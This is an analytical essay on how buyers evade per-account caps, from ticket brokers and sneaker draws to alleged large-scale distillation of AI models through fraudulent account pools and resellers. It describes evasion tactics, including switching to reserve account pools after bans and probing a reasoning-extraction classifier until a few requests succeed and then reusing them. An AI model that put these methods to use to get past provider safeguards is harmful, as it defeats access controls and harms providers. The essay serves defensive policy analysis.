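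In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The companies must now hand over internal data and communications. They filed their formal answer in October, with 16 defences. As in Key's case, the court has decided only that the claims can proceed.

The FTC's two cases are slightly awkward to argue together. Against Key, it has to show that Ticketmaster used real controls to enforce its limits, while against Live Nation it alleges that the company let brokers past them. Live Nation's lawyers say the ruling against Key "only bolsters" their defence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. The FTC's claims are compatible if the controls stopped ordinary customers and Ticketmaster made exceptions for brokers,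 but the FTC will need evidence of that.

### Elite Events and REPS

In July 2026, the FTC settled with another broker, Elite Events, which it had accused of using hundreds of buyers, many of them outside the United States, to exceed ticket limits at more than 2,400 events. The FTC announced a civil penalty of more than $10.7 million, but Elite and its two owners cannot afford the full amount and will pay only $300,000 unless they turn out to have lied about their finances.

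AJC puts the alleged total at more than 100,000 tickets since July 2022, so the payment comes to less than $3 a ticket. The full penalty would have been roughly $100 a ticket. For one Metallica concert, Elite allegedly bought tickets for $50 to $270 each and resold them for $100 to $400. A broker who expected to make a payment of only $3 a ticket, some years later, would have little reason to stop.

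The settlement's other terms may matter more. The order permanently bars Elite and its owners from using multiple accounts or IP addresses to get around limits. They also may not pay for tickets with a card or bank account in anyone else's name. This makes their purchases easier to add up, although the seller still has to check them.

In the largest and most recent case, the Justice Department filed a complaint on 15 October 2026 against REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, and three of its executives (Alston 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). The government alleges that since 2022 REPS has spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows. REPS also allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave staff a troubleshooting guide called the "Error Bible" (Giacomazzo 2026,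 *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*).

Ticketmaster already knew of REPS. The 2018 slide lists a broker called Reps & Company with 1,074 accounts and 102,968 tickets, the most of the five brokers.

The table compares the concerts for which the government has said how many accounts were involved. All of the figures are allegations, and each margin is the resale gain divided by the number of accounts.

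| Broker and concert | Accounts | Tickets | Posted limit | Tickets per account | Margin per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 6 | 5.6 | $2,433 |
| Key, Bruce Springsteen | 277 | 1,530 | 4 | 5.5 | $75 |
| Elite, Metallica | 75 | 277 | 6 | 3.7 | Not given |
| REPS, Beyoncé | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 4 to 8 | 5.9 | about $640 |
| REPS, Pitbull | 700 | 5,430 | Not given | 7.8 | about $170 |

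The government probably chose these concerts because they were striking, so they are a poor guide to what brokers typically buy, but they show that a broker can profit from hundreds of accounts even when each one earns little. Elite's accounts bought well under the limit on average, perhaps because smaller orders attract less attention or because some accounts failed to get all the tickets they tried for. Elite could have bought the same tickets with 47 accounts instead of 75.

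### Sneaker draws

Retailers of limited-edition sneakers face a similar problem, usually with a limit of one pair per customer. They can sell the pairs to whoever checks out first or hold a draw among everyone who enters within a set period. In a first-come sale, fast software and many accounts each give a broker an advantage over ordinary customers. In a draw, speed does not help, but each extra account still gives the broker another chance to win.

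Suppose a retailer has 1,000 pairs of sneakers, 20,000 customers each want a pair, and a broker enters with 500 accounts. In a first-come sale, if the broker's software is fast enough, every account gets a pair and the broker takes half the stock. In a draw, the same 500 accounts win about 24 pairs on average. To win half the stock, the broker would need 20,000 accounts.

If each pair resells at a $100 profit, an account earns $100 in the first-come sale and about $5 on average in the draw. If each account costs $10, using many accounts is unprofitable for a single draw. But an account that survives three similar draws earns about $15, so the retailer still has to find and close accounts between draws.

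Losing a draw can also be cheap, because entrants usually pay only if they win. Ticketmaster's Verified Fan presales resemble a draw in that people register in advance and then wait to see whether they receive a code. Key's flyers offered most of the money only when a code arrived, so an account that never received one cost the company $5.

A draw gives the retailer more time, however. It can compare all the entries before choosing winners, whereas in a first-come sale it has seconds to decide whether an order is genuine. It can also limit laborious checks to the winners, for example by asking 1,000 people to show identification when they collect their shoes instead of asking everyone who entered.

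The number of entries a retailer blocks is a poor measure of how well this works. Suppose 20,000 genuine entries and 20,000 from brokers compete for 1,000 pairs, and the retailer's filter blocks 18,000 of the brokers' entries. The remaining 2,000 will still win about 91 pairs, compared with about 500 for the brokers without the filter. If the filter also rejects 5% of genuine entries by mistake, 1,000 customers lose their chance of a pair, and the brokers' share rises slightly, to about 95 pairs. To judge the filter, the retailer needs to know who received the shoes and how many real customers it turned away.

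## Multiple accounts on AI model APIs

AI companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A customer with enough accounts can exceed the per-account caps, much as a ticket broker does. But these customers often pay for what they use, and a provider with spare computing capacity can serve them without turning anyone else away. Providers mostly object to who these customers are and what they do with the models.

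### Why one party opens many accounts

The simplest reason to open multiple accounts is to collect the free allowance on each. Another is to exceed a paid quota. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes accounts that sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, and inferred that DeepSeek was spreading its requests across the accounts ("load balancing"), partly to get more requests through.

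Resellers open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who can't buy it directly or prefer not to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Such an account is the reverse of a Sybil identity because many people share one identity.

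Many of the resellers' customers are in places where the provider does not sell. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For these companies the cap is in effect zero, so even one account exceeds it. They need many accounts because Anthropic keeps closing the ones it finds.

The most disputed reason for using multiple accounts is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which requires a large number of outputs. The most useful outputs are reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but providers now usually show customers only a summary of these.

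One operation can serve several of these purposes. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. If so, Moonshot used the same accounts to get access from a barred region, resell it and distill Claude. Other heavy users had no interest in training a model. A Chinese app studio, for example, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through resold access for its network of more than 20 dating apps, where Claude played many of the people users thought they were meeting.

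### What the providers have reported

Almost all the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse. Both have also cited distillation in arguing for US export controls. They can see traffic that nobody else can, so their counts of exchanges are probably sound for the accounts they identified. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging who was behind those accounts.

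In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had produced more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400. Anthropic did not say how long each campaign lasted, so daily rates cannot be calculated.

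One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and its network carried ordinary customers' requests along with the distillation traffic. Anthropic didn't say how many of those accounts are among the 24,000. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If the first count was complete and ran to the end of June, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges in July, or 3.9 million a day, which is more than the peak Anthropic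 reported. The first count may have ended earlier in June, but more likely Anthropic later found Alibaba traffic that it had missed. A provider can apparently overlook most of one owner's accounts for weeks, even when it is looking hard for them.

The September disclosure covers seven laboratories, and Anthropic gave a total for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

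| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

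These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may be because Anthropic got better at recognising the traffic.

The other two laboratories show that a company can obtain Claude's outputs without opening accounts under false names. SenseTime's training data included transcripts it bought from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with the models.

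OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a similar campaign against OpenAI's models that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). By 28 July, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users and stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding details for security reasons. Security experts at Google and elsewhere say that Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets, which fits the pattern but does not confirm any particular accusation.

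### How much each account did

For some of this traffic, the counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same period, so dividing exchanges by accounts gives the average per account.

| Traffic | Accounts | Exchanges per day | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 77,000 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 1,500 | 20,000 | about 13 |
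| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | 30,000 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's July case, two days | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 |

The Zhipu row is the least certain. Anthropic mentions 273 accounts over ten days and 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June, and the row is based on the assumption that these are the same ten days. Anthropic also attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu for that period. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

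The Moonshot figure covers only the requests that Moonshot forwarded for its customers in one ten-day period, just over 1% of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to it from May to July. Moonshot was also using a reseller's network. If other customers shared those accounts, the accounts averaged more than 5.6 requests a day.

Even Alibaba's rate is modest, at about 36 exchanges an hour per account. A single developer with a coding agent can easily exceed that while the agent is working. A cap of 60 requests a minute, like Mathub's cap for each bot, would allow 86,400 a day, so 35 accounts running constantly could have handled Alibaba's peak, but Alibaba used a hundred times as many. Model providers usually also cap tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and long coding tasks use a lot of them, so a token cap may explain some of the difference. An owner who expects bans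 also has reason to keep far more accounts than the caps require.

To cut Alibaba's peak by 90% with a request cap alone, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about 86 requests a day, because Alibaba had 3,500 accounts. That cap would have interrupted many honest developers, and Alibaba could have returned to its old volume with 35,000 accounts. The same cap would not have reduced Moonshot's forwarded requests, assuming they were spread fairly evenly across accounts. To halve those, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about three requests a day.

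No single per-account cap can therefore catch these campaigns without also restricting ordinary customers. The provider has to add up activity across accounts to see the excess. Anthropic similarly says that the content of a typical distillation prompt looks harmless, and that the pattern emerges only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

A cap is still useful when combined with fast bans, because an account can produce at most its cap multiplied by its lifetime. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after they began distilling. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account that lasted two hours would yield about 71 exchanges, so 3 million exchanges a day would take about 42,000 new accounts a day. Without a cap, the owner could use each account ten times as fast and need only about 4,200. A cap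 of 36 exchanges an hour would prevent this but would also frustrate developers. A provider could apply the cap only to new accounts, but it would then be treating honest newcomers worse than established customers.

### Banning accounts and tracing organisations

Banning accounts one at a time does little to a reseller with thousands of them. In February, Anthropic wrote that whenever it banned an account in one of these resellers' networks, a new one took its place. Banning a whole group is more disruptive, but Alibaba used two main pools of accounts to reach Claude. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

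Group detection can make a large set of accounts unprofitable, but the risk is much smaller for an owner who keeps a separate group in reserve. The reserve costs money, though. Anthropic did not report how much Alibaba's traffic fell during the switch or how long the second pool survived, so it is hard to say whether the ban was a serious setback or a brief interruption.

OpenAI also bans accounts in groups. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's November update, reports that OpenAI banned several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in a week and that bans rose over the summer. Like Live Nation's count of blocked bots, these totals are a poor measure of success because they also rise when the provider's opponents open more accounts.

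Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can act against everything the organisation controls. It therefore adds up activity by owner instead of by account, which changes the aggregation unit. Moonshot's 5.6 requests per account per day become 30,000 requests a day from one company that should be making none. Anthropic infers which accounts are under common control from evidence such as network addresses and request metadata. In February, it matched some metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

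The organisation in the provider's records may be fictitious. Anthropic had to ban a "fleet of throwaway organizations", as well as accounts belonging to the studio's employees, to shut down the dating-app operation. A cap per registered organisation would have failed there because the operator could register many organisations, just as it could evade a cap per account by opening many accounts.

Resellers cause a different problem, because one account can carry requests from several customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that linked those accounts would have found the reseller that controlled them, but still not known which requests came from which customer. This matters less when every customer is barred anyway. Resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and banning a stolen key stops the victim's work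 until the company gets a new one.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that do not comply. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it said were the most commonly exploited. Neither measure affects a company that buys finished transcripts.

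Anthropic sends technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shared details of the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A network that one provider has identified may also be buying access from others. For its February findings, Anthropic could in some cases confirm who was responsible because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

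Sharing also addresses displacement, where a distiller who meets resistance on one model moves to another. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity outputs from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic, it gave up because of the model's safeguards and moved to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, which it judged easier. But if one company's attribution is mistaken, sharing it could cause an innocent customer to lose access to several services at once.

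### Making the outputs less useful

A provider can also leave the accounts open and reduce what a distiller gains from them. This makes every account less valuable, including those the provider has not found. In the break-even condition, reducing the gain lowers *v*, the value of each extra unit, while bans shorten *T*.

Tests of training on reasoning traces suggest how large the effect could be. In an Anthropic test that 许 describes, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, or 8.6 percentage points lower. Without the model's score before any distillation, it is impossible to say what share of the benefit the summaries removed. OpenAI ran a comparable experiment on coding and defensive security tasks and also found that a student model learned more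 from exact traces than from summaries.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested through distillation by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the company's claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. These are the same claim, since a tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold reduction is 99%.

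The measure is reasoning extracted, so it would fall even if the distillers kept every account they had. 许 describes three layers of defence:

- Restrictions on how customers can use Claude's stored reasoning. Some apply only to API accounts opened after 31 August 2026, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning.
- A two-stage classifier, a system that recognises attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them.
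- Penalties for repeated attempts, including tighter usage limits on the account and charges for blocked requests.

The first two layers protect the reasoning itself, and only the third depends much on an account's history. 许 doesn't break down the reduction by layer, but most of it probably came from protecting outputs. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, which presumably helped, though its earlier bans had not stopped the traffic from growing. The 90 to 99% reduction is therefore poor evidence that a provider can enforce a cap per owner.

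Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to a method it had not yet recognised, its figures would show a reduction that had not happened. The summaries do not protect the final answers, which anyone with an account can still get.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

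The fall in the success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% makes a successful request take longer to find, but whoever finds one can reuse it. Anthropic describes one laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests, found that a few succeeded, and reused what worked in a larger campaign. The provider therefore still has to notice and fix the weakness quickly after a success. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, the average number of attempts per success would rise from about two to 500. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic has done since 24 September, would then make each success very expensive, and spreading the attempts over more accounts would not reduce the bill.

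These defences can harm honest customers. 许 puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier below 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of legitimate requests, a developer who sends 10,000 requests a day could lose up to ten and still pay for them. The figure covers only blocked requests, so it doesn't show how many independent users Anthropic wrongly links to a distillation network and bans, which would be a much worse mistake for those users.

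O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. A reasoning trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it may let a bad process run longer. This is a loss for companies that supervise their own agents. A provider could reduce this loss by showing full traces to verified customers, though a distiller would then have a reason to obtain a verified customer's account.

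Distillers also bring in revenue. Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount by refusing their traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens, and acknowledges that the commercial incentive is to do nothing. A ticket company that earns fees from brokers has the same incentive, but a model provider has a stronger reason to act because distillers may use what they buy to build a competing product.

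### The legal argument

Some of the companies' critics accept that large-scale distillation happens but dispute the language used to describe it. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, argues against calling it theft. It considers distillation, as the AI companies describe it, very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current law. Distillation often breaches a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would leave the word without a clear limit.

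LawAI considers it more serious if a distiller used false identities, misrepresented its credentials or otherwise got around access limits. Doing so could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As with the BOTS Act, the legal risk would come more from how the buyer got past the seller's controls than from what it obtained. Such a claim would fit the account pools that Anthropic describes better than it would fit a laboratory that bought transcripts from a vendor.

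## Choosing whom to count

Anthropic responded to the account pools by adding up activity by organisation instead of by account. Any platform with a cap has to choose an aggregation unit, which is the entity over which it adds up activity before applying the cap. One owner can hold many units if they are easy to copy, but strangers have to share one allowance if the unit is too broad.

### Seven possible units

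Suppose an employee of a travel agency has an AI agent check prices on a hotel site. The site receives requests from one running copy of the agent, which identifies itself with an API key from the employee's account. The agency is the operator, and the model comes from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and runs on a cloud company's hardware. The hotel site could apply its cap on requests to any of these, or to the employee as a verified person.

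| Unit | Who can observe it | Cost of one more | Honest users a cap would hurt | Evasion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | The operator and whoever hosts the agent | Almost nothing | People who give one agent a long task | Starting more copies |
| API key | The service that issued it | Usually nothing | Companies whose agents share a key | Creating more keys |
| User account | The platform | Nothing to tens of dollars | Families and offices that share an account | Opening, buying or stealing accounts |
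| Verified person | Whoever checks the person's identity | The price of another person's cooperation | People without documents or with good reason to stay anonymous | Paying people to lend their identities |
| Operator | Payment companies, and platforms that check registrations | The cost of registering another organisation | Large companies, and firms that serve many customers | Shell companies and resellers |
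| Model developer | The developer, and sites to which an agent declares its model | Very high for a new model, but little for a switch to another | Every independent customer of the developer | Switching models, or running an open one |
| Owner of the compute | The cloud company and its chip suppliers | Very high for a data centre, but little for a second rental | Every tenant of the same data centre | Renting from several companies |

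Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an agent instance as a model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. The instance is the natural unit for stopping one misbehaving agent, but a poor one for a per-agent limit. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. They argue that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

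Agents can also create sub-agents. If an agent divides a job among 50 of them, a per-instance cap gives the job 50 allowances. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that a platform could count them together. The existing substitutes are weaker. An IP address can change, and several users may share it. An OAuth token, which a service issues so that a program can act for a user, works only at that service and does not connect an agent to its sub-agents.

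API keys are easier to count, but a key may cover one agent at one company and many at another. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity. Under a cap per key, a company that runs 100 agents on one key would get a hundredth of the allowance of a company that gives each of its 100 agents a key, even if the two do the same work.

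### One cap applied to three customers

Suppose a site allows 100 requests an hour per counted unit and has three honest customers:

- A hobbyist runs 300 agents from one account, using five API keys.
- A company has 2,000 employees, each with one account and one agent. The agents share 40 keys, one for each department.
- A software firm sells an app to 10,000 unrelated customers. Each has an account at the site and one agent, but the firm deploys the agents and sends all their requests through a single key.

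All three use the same model and the same cloud company. The table shows how many requests an hour each could make in total.

| Unit counted | Hobbyist | Company | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | 30,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| API key | 500 | 4,000 | 100 |
| User account | 100 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Verified person | 100 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operator | 100 | 100 | 100 |
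| Model developer or compute owner | A share of 100 | A share of 100 | A share of 100 |

If the site wants to treat people equally, counting verified persons works for all three, because everyone gets 100 requests. Counting operators is just as good for the hobbyist, whose agents would each get one request every three hours. But each of the company's employees would get one every 20 hours, and each of the app's customers one every 100 hours.

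The ranking changes if the site wants to limit how much any one buyer gets. If the company's 2,000 employees are all ordering for the company, a cap per person lets it multiply its allowance by its headcount, as the ticket broker Key claimed it could. The operator is then the best unit to count in the company's case, but it is still a terrible one for the software firm, whose customers are buying for themselves.

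The model developer and the compute owner are the last choices for whom to count in every case. If a million people use the same model and share a limit of 100 requests an hour, each would get one request every 10,000 hours, or less than one a year.

Accounts and verified persons look equivalent in the table only because all three customers are honest. If the hobbyist opened an account for each agent, the account cap would allow 30,000 requests an hour, while the person cap would still allow 100.

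Counting at two levels can solve the software firm's problem. The site sells the firm a limit of 1,000,000 requests an hour, and the firm limits each of its customers to 100. OpenAI advises developers to set a usage limit for each of their users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, for its Firebase app-building service, describes a limit shared by all the apps in a project and a separate setting that limits each user.

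However, the site then depends on the firm to count its customers honestly. A firm that pays for every request gains nothing by inventing customers, but if the site grants a free allowance for each customer, a firm with 1,000 real customers could report 10,000 and get ten times its share. Customers can also open several accounts with the firm, which the site is unlikely to notice.

### What AI providers count today

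The large AI providers mostly apply their limits to organisations or to divisions within them. OpenAI, for example, sets limits for each organisation and each project within it. A customer who creates a hundred API keys therefore gets no extra capacity, which removes the easiest way to evade a limit by splitting usage.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, in which an organisation can set lower limits for its workspaces, but the organisation-wide limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. Anthropic also applies per-organisation limits to the agents it hosts. But the counted unit may depend on where the customer buys Claude. According to documentation from May 2026, AWS applied the starting limits to each workspace for customers who bought through its platform.

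Anthropic's monthly spending cap rises from $500 on its Start tier to $200,000 on its Scale tier. Matching one Scale organisation would take 400 Start organisations, so an honest heavy user has good reason to move up a tier instead of splitting usage across many organisations. Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits than the standard ones, which it describes as a measure against fraud. This makes new organisations less useful to an evader, but it also slows down honest newcomers.

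Google applies the Gemini API's request limits per project, not per key, but its billing documentation says rate limits are determined at the billing account level, and one account may hold several projects. The two descriptions are compatible if the account's tier sets the size of the limit and each project gets a separate limit of that size. A customer with five projects would then have five request allowances.

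In March 2026 Google added a monthly spending cap that applies to the whole billing account (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). On the first paid tier the cap is $250, regardless of how many projects the customer has.

For most models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft gives each subscription a separate quota in each region and does not enforce quotas across a tenant, which is a customer organisation's overall account. In Microsoft's example, the quota for one model is 5 million tokens a minute. A customer with three subscriptions, each used in ten regions, would have 30 such quotas, or 150 million tokens a minute in total. Microsoft openly tells customers that they can get more capacity by spreading their work across regions, so this isn't evasion.

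That is starting to change. In May 2026 Microsoft began pooling quotas across regions for two audio models, and it plans to do the same for new models and some other existing ones. Microsoft also adds up each tenant's usage across all its subscriptions. Customers whose total exceeds a monthly threshold may get slower responses when demand is high, but Microsoft does not block them for exceeding it.

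| Provider | Unit for request limits | Unit for monthly spending caps | What a customer can still multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Organisation | Organisations |
| Anthropic | Organisation | Organisation | Organisations |
| Google, Gemini API | Project | Billing account | Projects, for requests only, and billing accounts |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Subscription and usually region | Not given | Subscriptions and usually regions |

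None of these units is the owner. Customers create the organisations in a provider's records, and one owner can create many, as the dating-app studio did with its throwaway organisations. The limits work well against customers who don't lie about who they are, and these are probably most of the people who would otherwise create extra keys.

### Operator, developer or compute owner

The argument for counting operators is that they control what the agents do. An operator decides how many agents to run, writes their instructions and can stop them. A per-operator cap therefore applies to the party that can reduce the agents' activity.

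To count by operator, a platform has to know who the operators are. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. To show why platforms might want it, they cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by making music with AI and streaming it from fake accounts. A platform that added up plays by account owner would have had a better chance of noticing him.

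Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. A trusted intermediary could hold operators' names and release them only when someone has good reason to ask. To enforce a cap, the platform only needs to know whether two agents have the same operator, so it may not need the operator's name.

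Responsibility can also be spread over several parties. An employee may instruct an agent, a manager may review its work, and the company may benefit. A contractor who runs agents for 20 clients is one operator acting for 20 owners, so a cap per operator would hurt the contractor's clients just as it hurts the software firm's.

Model developers are much easier to identify, because there are few at the frontier and they keep records of who uses their models. But a developer's customers are independent of each other. If a hotel site set one cap for all agents running on Claude, a person's access would depend on how many strangers had chosen the same model. The cap would also push customers towards less popular models, or towards open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

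The developer is more useful as the one counting. It can see one customer's agents across 50 different sites, while each site sees only the agents that visit it. But the developer can count only agents that use its own API, and a reseller's account may hide many customers.

The argument for counting compute owners is that hardware is hard to hide. A data centre needs buildings, power and thousands of expensive chips, so a script can't create another one. But a cloud company may know only that a customer rented 100 chips for a month, not whether the customer was running a chatbot or 10,000 agents on a ticket site. The hobbyist in the example rents no chips, because the agents reach their model through an API. The cloud company's customer is the model provider, so counting by compute customer would group the hobbyist with everyone else who uses that provider.

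### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Governments could require cloud companies to find out who their customers are. Banks already have to do this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, meant to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies verify any customer whose computing power could exceed a threshold. They would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and report high-risk cases to the government.

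Later proposals add enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) would have cloud companies keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce rules, but only for the development and deployment of the most advanced models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, and would have regulators inspect the companies' records.

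Customers can get around a threshold by splitting their rentals among companies. A customer who wants twice the threshold could rent just under it from each of three cloud companies, and none would have to check. To detect this, a regulator would have to collect and combine the companies' records, or the companies would have to be willing to share them. The thresholds in these schemes are also meant to catch the training of very large models, so they would miss most people who run agents.

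In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report foreign transactions that could lead to training a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a record in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders the rule was based on.

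The US has since taken a different approach, using export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from those countries.

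Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in another country if the supplier finds out who the parent is. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will be put to such use.

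The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that US export rules use to compare chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as one, so a supplier can't stay below the threshold by splitting one large facility into several smaller ones on paper.

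But the count seems to be by data centre, not by customer. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 7 million units in the same data centre would together exceed the threshold, while one company that rents 7 million units in each of two unlinked data centres apparently would not. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comments, which the Bureau will accept until 19 January 2027.

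The rule is therefore current law on investigating who is behind a compute customer, but it covers only certain countries and very large amounts of computing power. It doesn't require cloud companies to identify customers in general, and it doesn't help a ticket site tell whether 300 agents have the same owner.

### When many owners' agents act alike

Counting by owner limits what one owner can do in total, but not what many unrelated owners can do together when their agents do the same thing at the same time. Agents are more likely to do this if they run on the same model and have similar instructions.

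Suppose 50,000 people each have one agent watching a shop for a price cut. When the price drops, every agent sends one request within the same second, but the shop can handle only 5,000 a second. A cap of one request per owner per minute, or even per hour, would not help, because no owner would exceed it. If the agents spread the same requests evenly over a minute, the shop would receive about 830 a second, which it could easily handle.

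The same can happen in a market. If 50,000 agents with different owners each sell $1,000 of an asset on the same signal, they sell $50 million in total. Each owner is responsible for only 0.002% of that, so an exchange that looked only for large sellers would find none.

In cases like these, the platform needs a measure that applies to the whole population, such as capping total requests, putting everyone in a queue or pausing trading. OpenAI returns an overload error when a model has too many requests, even if the customer is within its own limits. It also advises customers to add a small random delay before retrying, which spreads out the retries and reduces the peak without anyone having to know who owns which account.

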